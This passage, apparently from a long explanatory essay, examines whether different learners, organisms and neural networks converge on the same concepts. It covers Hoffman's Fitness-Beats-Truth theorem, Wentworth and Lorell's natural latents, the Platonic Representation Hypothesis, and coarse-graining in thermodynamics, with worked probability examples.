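| Food | Chance of producing $x_1$ | Chance of producing $x_2$ | How common | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/7 | 20 |
| $w_2$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/7 | 4 |
| $w_3$ | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/7 | 3 |

The organism must choose between a food that produces $x_1$ and one that produces $x_2$. The overall chance of sensing $x_1$ is

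$$P(x_1)=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac17+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac37+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac37=\tfrac{13}{28}.$$

Given $x_1$, the probabilities of the three foods are therefore 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Similarly, $P(x_2)=15/28$, and given $x_2$ the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5.

The Truth organism's best guess for $x_1$ is $w_2$, with fitness 4, and its best guess for $x_2$ is $w_3$, with fitness 3. It chooses $x_1$. The Fitness-only organism calculates

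$$F(x_1)=\tfrac{1}{13}\cdot 20+\tfrac{9}{13}\cdot 4+\tfrac{3}{13}\cdot 3=5,$$

$$F(x_2)=\tfrac15\cdot 20+\tfrac15\cdot 4+\tfrac35\cdot 3=6.6,$$

and chooses $x_2$. On average the Truth organism gets 5 and the Fitness-only organism gets 6.6, so Truth has picked the worse of the two options. It goes wrong because it treats its best guess as certain and so ignores a one-in-five chance of the food worth 20. (Critics object that an organism can care about the truth without throwing away its uncertainty.)

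### The theorem and its proof

The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem generalises from this example. As the preprint states it, over all possible fitness functions and all possible priors (the probabilities $P(w)$), the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of sensory states. To dominate is to drive the other strategy to extinction. The result covers infinite populations and sufficiently large finite ones. It also covers fitness functions that change over time, since at any moment both strategies face the same one. The abstract of the journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), gives no formula but likewise claims that the dominance increases with the size of the perceptual space. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, which builds on the theorem,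 quotes the same expression.

The proof starts from the fact that Fitness-only picks the sensory state with the highest expected fitness, $x_F$. If $x_T$ is the state Truth picks, then $F(x_T)\le F(x_F)$ by definition.

Now suppose that two organisms choose in turn, and each is equally likely to go first. If $x_T$ and $x_F$ are different, a Fitness-only organism that meets a Truth organism always gets its favourite, and a Truth organism that meets its own kind can't average higher fitness than that. When two Fitness-only organisms meet, each gets its favourite half the time and its second choice half the time. A Truth organism that meets a Fitness-only organism gets $x_T$, whose expected fitness is at most that of Fitness-only's second choice. So Fitness-only does at least as well as Truth against either opponent, and generally better, which is the condition for it to take over the population.

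The only obstacle is the case where both strategies have the same favourite. Prakash and colleagues estimate how often this happens by counting. With $n$ sensory states there are $n$ ways for the favourites to coincide, and they divide this by the $n(n-1)/2$ ways of pairing the states:

$$\frac{n}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2}{n-1},\qquad 1-\frac{2}{n-1}=\frac{n-3}{n-1}.$$

The count is strange because those $n(n-1)/2$ pairs each contain two different states and so leave out the coincidences, but the inequality $F(x_T)\le F(x_F)$ still holds.

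| Sensory states | Lower bound on the probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

With two sensory states the formula gives −1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the preprint's own example. Humans can tell apart an enormous number of sights and sounds, so for them the bound is very close to 1. The bound applies to how often Fitness-only wins, and the margin may still be tiny.

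### How much follows

Hoffman's theory combines several claims, and the theorem doesn't support them all equally. The most modest is that percepts leave things out. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the theorem more or less assumes it, because the organism has a finite set of sensory states while the world may have infinitely many states.

A stronger claim is that percepts do not share the structure of the world. For example, a patch that looks as if it has more food than another needn't have more of anything. The theorem bears on this claim only indirectly, by challenging the usual reason for thinking that our percepts do share the world's structure, that selection rewards organisms for estimating the true state of the world. But the theorem takes the link between the world and the sensory states as given, and that link could preserve any amount of structure. Fitness-only would still do at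 least as well as Truth if its sensory states matched quantities of food perfectly.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* addresses the stronger claim directly, with a different argument. If payoffs don't preserve some structure in the world, selection has no reason to favour percepts that do. The paper therefore asks what proportion of payoff functions preserve a given structure. Take order first, and suppose there are $n$ quantities of some resource and $m$ possible payoffs. There are $m^n$ payoff functions, and $(m-1)^n$ of them never reach the top payoff. Prakash and colleagues set those aside as implausible. Of the rest, the ones that preserve order are those that only ever rise or only ever fall (staying level is allowed), which gives the proportion

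$$\frac{2\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}}{m^n-(m-1)^n}.$$

With ten quantities and ten payoffs, this is 97,240 out of about 6.5 billion, or roughly one in 67,000. The proportion approaches zero as the numbers of quantities and payoffs grow. The paper proves similar results for the structures involved in rearranging objects, rotating and shifting them, and assigning probabilities to events. These results all depend on weighting every payoff function equally, however jagged it is. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the unbiased choice and say that any other weighting would have to be justified by the logic of natural selection.

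A way of perceiving only has to outcompete the alternatives to be favored by natural selection, so a simple rule of thumb is often enough. Proponents of this view therefore don't conclude that we perceive fitness accurately instead of truth.

Neither paper proves the most striking claim, that space, time and physical objects are not features of reality at all. The *Fitness Beats Truth* preprint concludes that we have no basis for assuming that the objective world is three-dimensional and full of objects, but it doesn't show that the world is otherwise. Hoffman's group also has an "Invention of Space-Time Theorem", which shows only that an observer could perceive an orderly space-time even if the world had none.

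Later papers go further. *Interfacing consciousness* (2024) says that when someone sees an apple, the probability that an apple is really there is "almost certainly zero", however they observe it. *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023) calls space-time "doomed", but it bases this claim on quantum field theory and gravity and turns to evolution only afterwards. Accepting the whole evolutionary argument does not require denying that objects such as tables exist.

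### From fitness to training objectives

Training improves a system's score on an objective. If that objective plays the role that reproductive fitness plays for an organism, Hoffman's argument suggests that the system will represent whatever distinctions improve its score, whether or not they match the structure of the world. Two learners with different objectives should then develop different interfaces.

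The kritres show how different the interfaces could be. Suppose two small networks each have a single internal state that can be on or off, and both receive quantities from 0 to 100. Engineers train one to report whether the quantity is large and the other to pick out quantities in the middle range. The first network's state is on above 50, and the second's is on between 25 and 75. Both are on for a quarter of the inputs, both are off for another quarter, and they disagree about the remaining half. Someone who knew one network's state would learn nothing about the other's, even though both respond to the same quantity and do their jobs perfectly.

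Neither the *Fitness Beats Truth* preprint nor *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* draws this inference. The second comes closest when it describes evolution as an algorithm of variation, selection and retention that needn't involve DNA or organisms. It mentions speculation that the algorithm also applies to art, music, language and social institutions, but doesn't mention trained networks. The conditional therefore extends Hoffman's argument and needs its own defence.

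The main difficulty is that many training objectives reward accuracy, which a fitness function does not. The preprint distinguishes a fitness function from a *loss function*, which standard models of perception use to penalise an estimate according to how far it is from the truth. A fitness function depends on the state of the world, not on the organism's estimate of it. An animal gets the same nourishment from a berry whatever it believes the berry to be. But engineers often train a network by comparing its answers with correct ones. A network that must report how many cans are in a square gains nothing by treating 0 and 10 as the same, because the useful thing for it to represent is the number of cans. The analogy with fitness is closer for systems that learn from rewards for what they do, as Mark's robots did.

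An objective that rewards accuracy does so only for the things it scores. The network that told stars from moons by location would have scored no better on its training pictures if it had represented their shapes. A language model is trained to predict what people write, which favors representing the distinctions people make in words. If Hoffman is right about human perception, those distinctions belong to the human interface, and a model that learned them perfectly would share our icons but be no closer to representing the reality behind them.

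## The view that the world's structure makes learners agree

Goodman explained our preference for "green" by how people have used the word, and Hoffman explains how things look to us by what is useful for us to see. Both trace our concepts to facts about us. Other researchers think our concepts reflect the world's own structure, which any capable learner will come to represent, much as two surveyors with different instruments will draw the same coastline.

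### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A gear consists of a vast number of jiggling atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, one needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, calls such a summary an *abstraction*. It keeps the information about a thing that matters elsewhere and drops the rest. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides his hypothesis into three claims:

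1. **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of the system.
2. **Convergence.** Many different kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries.
3. **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

Wentworth thinks that experiments must settle abstractability and human-compatibility, while convergence is more a matter for theorems.

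He believes in abstractability mainly because of chaos. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about a ball's path roughly doubles with each collision. After 30 collisions, an error of a nanometre has grown to about a metre, and nobody can predict where the balls will be. But collisions don't change the number of balls, their total energy or the volume of the box. Only those quantities remain useful for later predictions, and the ideal gas law is about them too.

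In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a similar result about distance, which he calls the telephone theorem. The theorem concerns a series of larger and larger shells around an object. Things affect only their neighbours, so information about the object can reach a distant shell only by passing through all the shells in between. Noise wipes out any information that is not passed on almost perfectly from shell to shell, so very little gets through. Every learner that wants to predict or influence distant things has only the same remaining information to work with. Wentworth said at the time that his mathematics did not yet cover the learners themselves.

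As evidence for human-compatibility, Wentworth points to how fast babies learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice while looking at an apple can soon recognise other apples. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures made of a million black or white dots, and so $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for picking out apples. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining rules, so a baby with no idea which rules were more likely would need to see every possible picture. Babies must already favour a small set of meanings, and Wentworth proposes that this set is the natural abstractions. However, the calculation doesn't show where the set comes from. If evolution had given all humans the same peculiar preferences, babies would learn words just as quickly.

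### Objections to the hypothesis

People don't all use the same concepts, even though their brains are very similar. In the comments under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with Western maps.

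Wentworth replies that the concepts people use do depend partly on their needs. People on a tropical island may never use the concept of snow. But he thinks that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so no two lie extremely close together. If two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, it will be the same notion, though one of them may also divide snow into finer kinds. So different learners may acquire different concepts from a common stock.

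Another reader distinguishes between a "useful abstraction hypothesis" and a "unique abstraction hypothesis". In one of Wentworth's examples, a sled goes down a slope. Billions of things could affect its speed, but scientists can get a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen. This is good evidence that useful summaries exist, but a different dozen might work equally well. Only the unique abstraction hypothesis, if true, would ensure that an AI system has the same concepts as we do.

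Wentworth concedes in the interview that his framework, because it is about probabilities, doesn't handle mathematical concepts such as groups in algebra, though he considers them very natural. He also accepts that a system could perform optimally without shared abstractions, since it could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out. He expects training to favour solutions that survive small changes to the data or the system's settings, and expects such solutions to use natural abstractions, but he has not proved either point.

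### Two agents with different latent variables

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result that bears on uniqueness. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Both divide what they observe into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they agree on how likely every combination is:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid M^A)=P(X_1,X_2\mid M^B),$$

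where $M^A$ is Alice's model and $M^B$ is Bob's. To explain the observations, Alice's model includes a latent variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's includes $\Lambda^B$. The two may be completely different, as with Quine's rival translations of "gavagai". Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that the value of his always fixes the value of hers. She has to be sure of this without knowing which latent he uses.

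They require each agent's latent to account for everything that connects $X_1$ with $X_2$. This condition is *mediation*:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

For instance, fever and cough often occur together because an infection causes both. If nothing else connects them, a doctor who knows whether a patient has the infection learns nothing more about the cough from the fever.

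The other condition is *redundancy*. A latent is redundant if either part of the observations is enough to work it out, which means that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of all the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature of both, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk reveal nothing about those in the other, so temperature also mediates. Other quantities satisfy only one of the conditions, or neither:

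| Candidate latent | Makes the chunks independent? | Can be read off from either chunk? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, plus the position of one molecule in the left chunk | Yes | No |
| Whether the temperature is above 20°C | No | Yes |
| Position of one molecule in the left chunk | No | No |

(All of these answers are approximate, since no finite chunk gives a perfect reading of the temperature.)

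### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The paper's central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Intuitively, anything that can be learned from either part of the world alone is information the two parts share, and a mediator has to contain all the information they share.

A short calculation proves the exact case when $\Lambda'$ has separate possible values. Fix a value of $\Lambda$, and let $p$ be the probability that $\Lambda'$ then has some particular value $v$. By redundancy, $\Lambda'=v$ happens exactly when $f_1(X_1)=v$, and also exactly when $f_2(X_2)=v$, so each of these events has probability $p$, and so does the event that both occur. But $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so the probability that both occur is also $p\times p$. Therefore

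$$p=p^2,$$

and $p$ must be 0 or 1. Once $\Lambda$ is known, no uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remains.

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's latent, whatever it is, mediates, so by the theorem it determines Alice's. Naturalness is therefore *sufficient* to guarantee translation. For example, if Alice uses temperature, Bob might use temperature and the position of some molecule, or a quantity that nobody has named, but the value of his latent will always fix the temperature.

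It is also *necessary*. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once he knows $X_1$, he can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. He can also use $X_2$, for the same reason. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in every case, it must be a function of $X_1$ and also of $X_2$, which is what redundancy requires. Alice's latent already has to mediate, so it must be natural.

The theorem guarantees a translation in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's doesn't, such as the position of that molecule, and she may have no way to express it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information. Even then, they could differ in form as much as a temperature in Celsius and an encrypted version of it, and the translation between them might be a lookup table too long for anyone to write down. Wentworth and Lorell say that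 agents who want to communicate still have the hard task of finding out which words go with which latents.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real natural latents are nearly always approximate, so the theorem would have little practical use if it held only for exact ones. To measure how far a case falls short, Wentworth and Lorell use *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is already certain has an entropy of 0. Suppose that mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and that after seeing either part of the observations one still has at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. Then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$ to within

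$$\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}\ \text{bits}.$$

In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the median of the flips), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are $X_1$ and $X_2$. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias mediates exactly and $\epsilon_{\text{med}}=0$.

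The redundant variable is the majority result of the first batch. The first batch reveals it, and the second nearly always does too. If 700 of the second 1,000 flips were heads, the first batch almost certainly had a majority of heads as well. The second batch leaves much doubt only when the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell add up all the possible pairs of totals on a computer and find that Carol, after seeing the second batch, has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first majority.

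They also check this figure roughly by hand. A thousand flips give the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.03$ either way, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. Carol has roughly 1 bit of uncertainty in that range and almost none elsewhere, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then gives a bound of $0+2\times 0.058\approx 0.12$ bits. Before learning anything, Carol has 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority, and if someone tells her the bias, at most 0.12 bits remain. The bound is loose. It counts the redundancy error twice, although the first batch has no error, and the paper leaves it to the reader to show that a bound of 0.058 bits also holds. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

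The same bound of 0.12 bits applies to any other latent that makes the two batches independent. Bob may describe the coin in terms Carol has never heard of, but his description must still nearly determine which side came up more often. The majority result isn't a natural latent, because the two batches share more information than that. A coin that gives 900 heads in one batch will probably give about 900 in the other. The coin's bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, since each batch gives a good estimate of it.

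### What the theorems assume

The theorems require Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. They therefore don't apply to Goodman's puzzle, where people who think in terms of "green" and "grue" make different predictions about future emeralds. They also don't apply to the colour learner and the shape learner, who disagree about the red circle. This is a serious restriction for systems that must work in unfamiliar conditions.

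The agents must also agree on how to split up their observations, and so must have observations in common. The two kinds of kritre don't receive the same percepts, since one sees quantity and the other sees the middle range. The theorems also don't require the observations to be veridical. If Hoffman is right that our percepts are only icons, two agents with the same icons could still share natural latents, which would then be patterns among the icons.

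Both latents must also mediate, meaning that the parts of an observation are independent of each other given the latent. The agents in the paper try to explain fully how their observations are connected. A network that learns to separate stars from moons is not trained to do this, and it may succeed without any internal variable given which the two halves of a picture are independent.

Finally, natural latents need not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read off from each of the two parts separately and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Suppose that two neighbouring towns each have rain on half of all days and that their weather matches on nine days out of ten. The only quantities that can be read off with certainty from each town's weather separately are those that never change, and they don't explain why the weather usually matches, so there is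 no exact natural latent. The obvious approximations are also poor. If the latent is one town's weather, knowing the other town's weather leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1 bit.

A weaker version of redundancy requires only that, after seeing one part, an observer learns nothing more about the latent from the other, even if the latent can't be fully read from either part. Latents that meet this weaker condition are called *stochastic*, and those that meet the original one are called *deterministic*. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that if an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too, but other researchers found a flaw in the proof. In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, which he had produced with the help of AI models and which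 a computer had checked.

The new proof shows that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. A commenter has since reported a proof that lowers the factor to 96, and Lorell's tests suggest that the true value is about 2. If a stochastic latent has an error of a thousandth of a bit, a factor of 1,771 allows a deterministic error of almost 1.8 bits, which is too much for the guarantee to be useful for a yes-or-no variable. A factor of 96 keeps the error below a tenth of a bit.

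None of this shows that learners will form natural latents. The 2025 paper suggests two reasons to expect convergence, though that wasn't its main subject. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it. A system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel would therefore benefit from using it. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. A system that must keep working when some inputs fail would benefit from tracking information it can recover from any one of its inputs.

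### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks with different objectives, different data and different kinds of input are converging, in their internal representations, on "a shared statistical model of reality". They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The shadows correspond to the networks' training data, and the hypothesis is that the networks are recovering more and more of the reality that casts them.

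This view holds that capable networks are becoming more alike, and that what they increasingly share reflects the world rather than, say, the habits of the engineers who build them. Huh and colleagues support the first claim by measuring how similarly image and language models group the same items. For the second, they rely mainly on an argument about an idealised world.

In that world, events happen one after another, and each event produces exactly one observation of each kind, such as one picture and one sentence. No two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell whether they came from events close together in time or from events picked at random. It does this by giving each observation a list of numbers $f(x)$ and multiplying the lists for the two observations together (the inner product). Huh and colleagues show that,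 under mild conditions, the best possible network satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur near each other, $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ are their separate probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance.

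Suppose that rain makes up 1% of events and open umbrellas another 1%, and that 0.5% of nearby pairs consist of rain followed by an umbrella. Chance alone would give 0.01%. The actual rate is 50 times that, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences will both learn this value, because each picture and each sentence stands for exactly one event and so occurs as often as that event does. The same holds for every other pair, so the two networks have the same similarity structure, apart from the constant.

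### Three pressures towards agreement

Real networks don't live in this world, so Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why ordinary training might push them in the same direction.

The more tasks a learner must do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A learner that only has to tell red squares from blue circles can store either colour or shape. If it must also name the colour of red circles, storing shape alone no longer works, and if it must name their shape as well, it needs both. Predicting text or hidden parts of images amounts to doing a very large number of tasks at once, so few representations should work for general-purpose systems trained this way.

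If a given objective has one best representation, or a small group of similar ones, then larger networks should learn similar representations even if their designs differ. Small networks may be unable to form the best representation, and each will then learn a different, inferior one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to form it.

**Simple solutions.** A learner that must report both colour $c$ and shape $s$ could store $(c, s)$, $(c, 10s)$ or something far more convoluted, and more tasks of the same kind won't determine which it stores. Huh and colleagues narrow the choice further by citing evidence that neural networks tend to find simple fits to their data even when training doesn't explicitly reward simplicity. They also conjecture that this tendency grows stronger as networks get larger.

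The argument relies heavily on the preference for simplicity, which is the part most open to Goodman's objection that what counts as simple depends on where one starts. Location was the easiest way for the fully connected network to tell stars from moons, while people go by shape. If the same things are simple for all large networks, they may well come to agree with one another, but whether they also come to agree with us depends on whether those things are simple for us too.

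### Limits that the hypothesis allows for

Huh and colleagues discuss several limits, including that different kinds of observation carry different information. Touch can reveal the shape of a ball but not its colour. No description fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but very hard to depict in a picture. The argument about the idealised world requires every kind of observation to contain everything about the event, so it fails in these cases.

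They therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis. When two networks' inputs carry different information, their representations will match only up to a limit, which depends on how much information the inputs share and on each network's capacity. A network trained only on text and one trained only on images could represent the layout of a room similarly but not the exact shade of its walls. Nobody knows how low this limit is in practice.

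The hypothesis also covers only systems that must do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a narrow job may allow efficient shortcuts that have nothing to do with how the world is. Convergence is uneven even among more general systems. Huh and colleagues noted in 2024 that robotics had no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because robots are slow and expensive, which limits the amount and variety of data they produce. Some of the convergence that does occur may arise because developers favour designs that suit the available computer chips.

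The measured agreement between language and image models is also modest. It reached 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

### A theorem about translation and a conjecture about training

Wentworth and Lorell's result is a theorem, so an experiment could show that a network doesn't meet its conditions but couldn't refute it. The Platonic hypothesis is a conjecture about what training produces, and it would be false if large, general networks stopped becoming more alike. IAIFI, an AI and physics institute, reports that Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang have proved that perfect convergence can occur. Such a proof has to start from a mathematical model of networks and their training, so it makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't establish it for the systems that companies build.

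The two ideas also concern different kinds of agreement. If Wentworth's imaginary system that encrypts its inputs modeled the gas perfectly, its internal states would still determine the temperature, so the theorem would hold for it, but its similarity structure would look nothing like an ordinary network's. Two networks that learned only about the weather in the two towns could have the same similarity structure even though there is no natural latent for them to find.

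Neither idea establishes human-compatibility, the third part of Wentworth's hypothesis. The theorem would apply to a person and a machine if both made the same predictions and the person's concept were a natural latent. Someone would have to show that these conditions hold for each concept separately, such as "tree" or "promise", and it is especially uncertain whether they hold for human values. Huh and colleagues' three pressures act on networks during training, but a human brain has far less data, and what counts as simple is different for it.

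## The view that agreement depends on shared data and pressures

Two learners may agree partly because they have similar data, similar tasks and similar limits on memory and energy. If any of these changed, they might stop agreeing. A May 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, takes this middle position. It accepts that different learners often arrive at the same concepts, but it attributes this to the pressures they share and doesn't treat it as proof that the concepts are features of the world.

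### Sharks, dolphins and squid

The essay compares learning to convergent evolution, in which animals with very different ancestors develop similar features. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) have much the same body shape because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the physics of water favours that shape.

But the shark-like shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in water too, and they look nothing like sharks. Biologists would call the shape convergent but also *contingent* on the backbone, because the physics of water produces it only in animals that already have one.

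Training a neural network resembles evolution in that both improve a system through many small changes. The essay therefore predicts that learners will form the same concepts if they have similar data, pressures and goals, and only a few good solutions are available. One commenter suggests that systems trained on chess would share many representations, while those of systems trained on a strategy game with many ways of building up a world would depend more on the path each system happened to take.

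A network's design can affect which concepts it forms. For example, image classifiers that must give consistent answers at several resolutions form concepts closer to human concepts than standard classifiers do. The concepts a learner forms may also depend on those it formed earlier.

An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2024) thinks design matters much less. In his experience, nearly all sufficiently large models trained for long enough on the same dataset converge on the same result, whatever their design. This is one engineer's impression, not a measurement, and the image classifiers seem to be a counterexample. But if he is right, agreement between two models may reflect their dataset more than the world.

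### Compression and the layers of a shared environment

Some pressures apply to almost every learner. Computation uses energy, so no physical system can do unlimited amounts of it, and a learner benefits from describing its surroundings in fewer bits. Describing an apple exactly, atom by atom, would take roughly $10^{25}$ numbers, but for most purposes a learner can treat it as one object and store only a few, such as its position and momentum. Arithmetic saves effort similarly, since anyone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need to learn it separately for oranges, sheep and coins. According to the essay, nearly everything that models the world, from animal brains to video-compression software, is likely to represent bodies in space.

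Learners also share their surroundings to different degrees. The essay describes four layers, and it illustrates them by asking which concepts visiting aliens would have:

| What the learners share | Concepts they should have in common |
|---|---|
| Physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect, how descriptions change with the point of view |
| Scale and kind of environment | Solid objects, liquids, containers, paths, agents, tools, obstacles, boundaries, markets |
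| Senses | No list, but learners that rely on sight should differ from those that rely on sonar or smell |
| Human text and other human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

Humans live at a scale of around one metre, one second and one kilogram. Aliens who shared only our physics, and not this scale, would understand our counting but might have no use for the concept of a container.

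These lists are expectations, and the essay doesn't derive them from anything more precise. It is also unclear how they apply to a language model trained only on text. Such a model has the innermost layer, human data, but it has no senses and doesn't exist at any particular scale.

### A game on a grid

A 2024 post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues for a similar list of conditions and adds that learners must have similar goals. It describes a hypothetical game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the square under it. At the end, the player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half.

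A program could play perfectly by storing 72 instructions, one for each combination of square and colour. If training penalised long programs, it might instead sort the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" and need only four. So a program that must save memory has a concept that an otherwise identical program lacks.

Suppose a second program also has to be short, but scores points for black squares in the central 4-by-4 block and white squares around the rim. According to the post, it should form the concepts "middle" and "rim". The middle has 16 squares, eight in each half of the grid, and the rim has 20, ten in each half, so knowing that a square is in the top half gives no information about whether it is in the middle. The two programs form unrelated concepts even though they have the same world, senses and memory limits.

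This is weaker evidence against natural abstractions than it looks. The grid starts in a random arrangement, so no square's colour reveals anything about any other's, and only the programs' goals give them a reason to group the squares. In the real world, the parts of a rabbit move together whatever the observer wants. One commenter also points out that if both programs played on the same grid, each would have to predict the other, so both would need all four concepts.

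### An argument from physics

Other defenders of the middle position start from the way people measure and describe the physical world. Their argument has three premises:

1. **Datasets are the world as measured by people.** Even the largest collection of data reflects human instruments and human choices.
2. **The large-scale variables of physics depend on a choice of coarse-graining.** To *coarse-grain* a system is to put its detailed states into groups and keep track only of the group.
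3. **Physical theories form a patchwork.** Each works at its own scale with its own concepts, and they don't all reduce neatly to a single theory.

If the premises are true, agreement between AI systems may show only that they learned from similar records of the human-scale world and have similar inductive biases. Systems trained on simulations of quantum mechanics or on the motions of galaxies might learn quite different concepts.

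The premise about datasets is plainly true. Most cameras record the light that human eyes can see, at frame rates that suit human vision, and people choose what to photograph. Even the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring for smashing particles together, ran at energies that physicists chose using existing theory.

How much this matters depends on how human choices affect the data. Some choices only leave things out. A photographer decides whether to take a picture of a rabbit, but the rabbit's ears are attached to its head either way. Other choices add patterns that don't exist in the world. If people mostly photograph fish they have just caught, a network may learn to treat hands as part of a fish. Two networks that shared this mistake would agree with each other, but only because of the photographers' choices.

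### How free is the choice of coarse-graining?

The premise about coarse-graining is central to the dispute because temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. The molecules of a gas can be arranged in a vast number of ways, and physicists group together the arrangements that have the same temperature, pressure and volume. Critics say that nothing in the molecules determines this grouping, and that an observer with other interests could choose a different one. *Is thermodynamics subjective* quotes the physicist Percy Bridgman's remark that thermodynamics "smells of its human origins".

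A light bulb makes a simpler test case. The following is a version of an example in *Coarse graining via adjoint functors*. Suppose that a switch flips every second between up and down, and that the bulb lights when the switch is up, unless it is broken. There are four detailed states:

| Switch | Bulb | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Working | Light |
| Down | Working | Dark |
| Up | Broken | Dark |
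| Down | Broken | Dark |

An observer who sees only the light will group the last three states together as "dark". This grouping is poor because it makes a perfectly regular system look unpredictable. Light is always followed by dark, but dark may be followed by light or by more dark.

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore (2003) explain that if the groups don't predict their own future as well as they could, an intelligent observer would then split them further, stopping once knowing the past adds nothing to knowing the present group. The observer of the bulb will notice that two dark seconds in a row mean a broken bulb. That gives three groups, "lit", "dark but working" and "broken", and the current group now predicts the next one exactly. The observer has no reason to split "broken" by the position of the switch, because the switch has no effect on a broken bulb.

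Shalizi and Moore show that, for a given set of observations, there is only one coarsest grouping with this property. The observer chooses what to observe, and the system's behaviour then determines the grouping. But another observer, who sees the switch and not the light, would need only "up" and "down" and would never form the concept of a broken bulb. Both observers have the best grouping for what they observe.

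The starting observations are also necessary. Without them, an observer who only had to predict the system's future group from its current group could put every state into one group and correctly predict that the system would stay in it.

Observers have less room to disagree about a gas near equilibrium. For a fixed number of molecules of an ideal gas, measuring pressure and volume sorts the microscopic states into the same groups as measuring temperature and entropy. Pressure, volume and temperature together also predict their own future values so well that no finer grouping would improve the prediction. Shalizi and Moore add that a purely subjective account of entropy would imply that an ice cube melts because someone has become ignorant enough about it.

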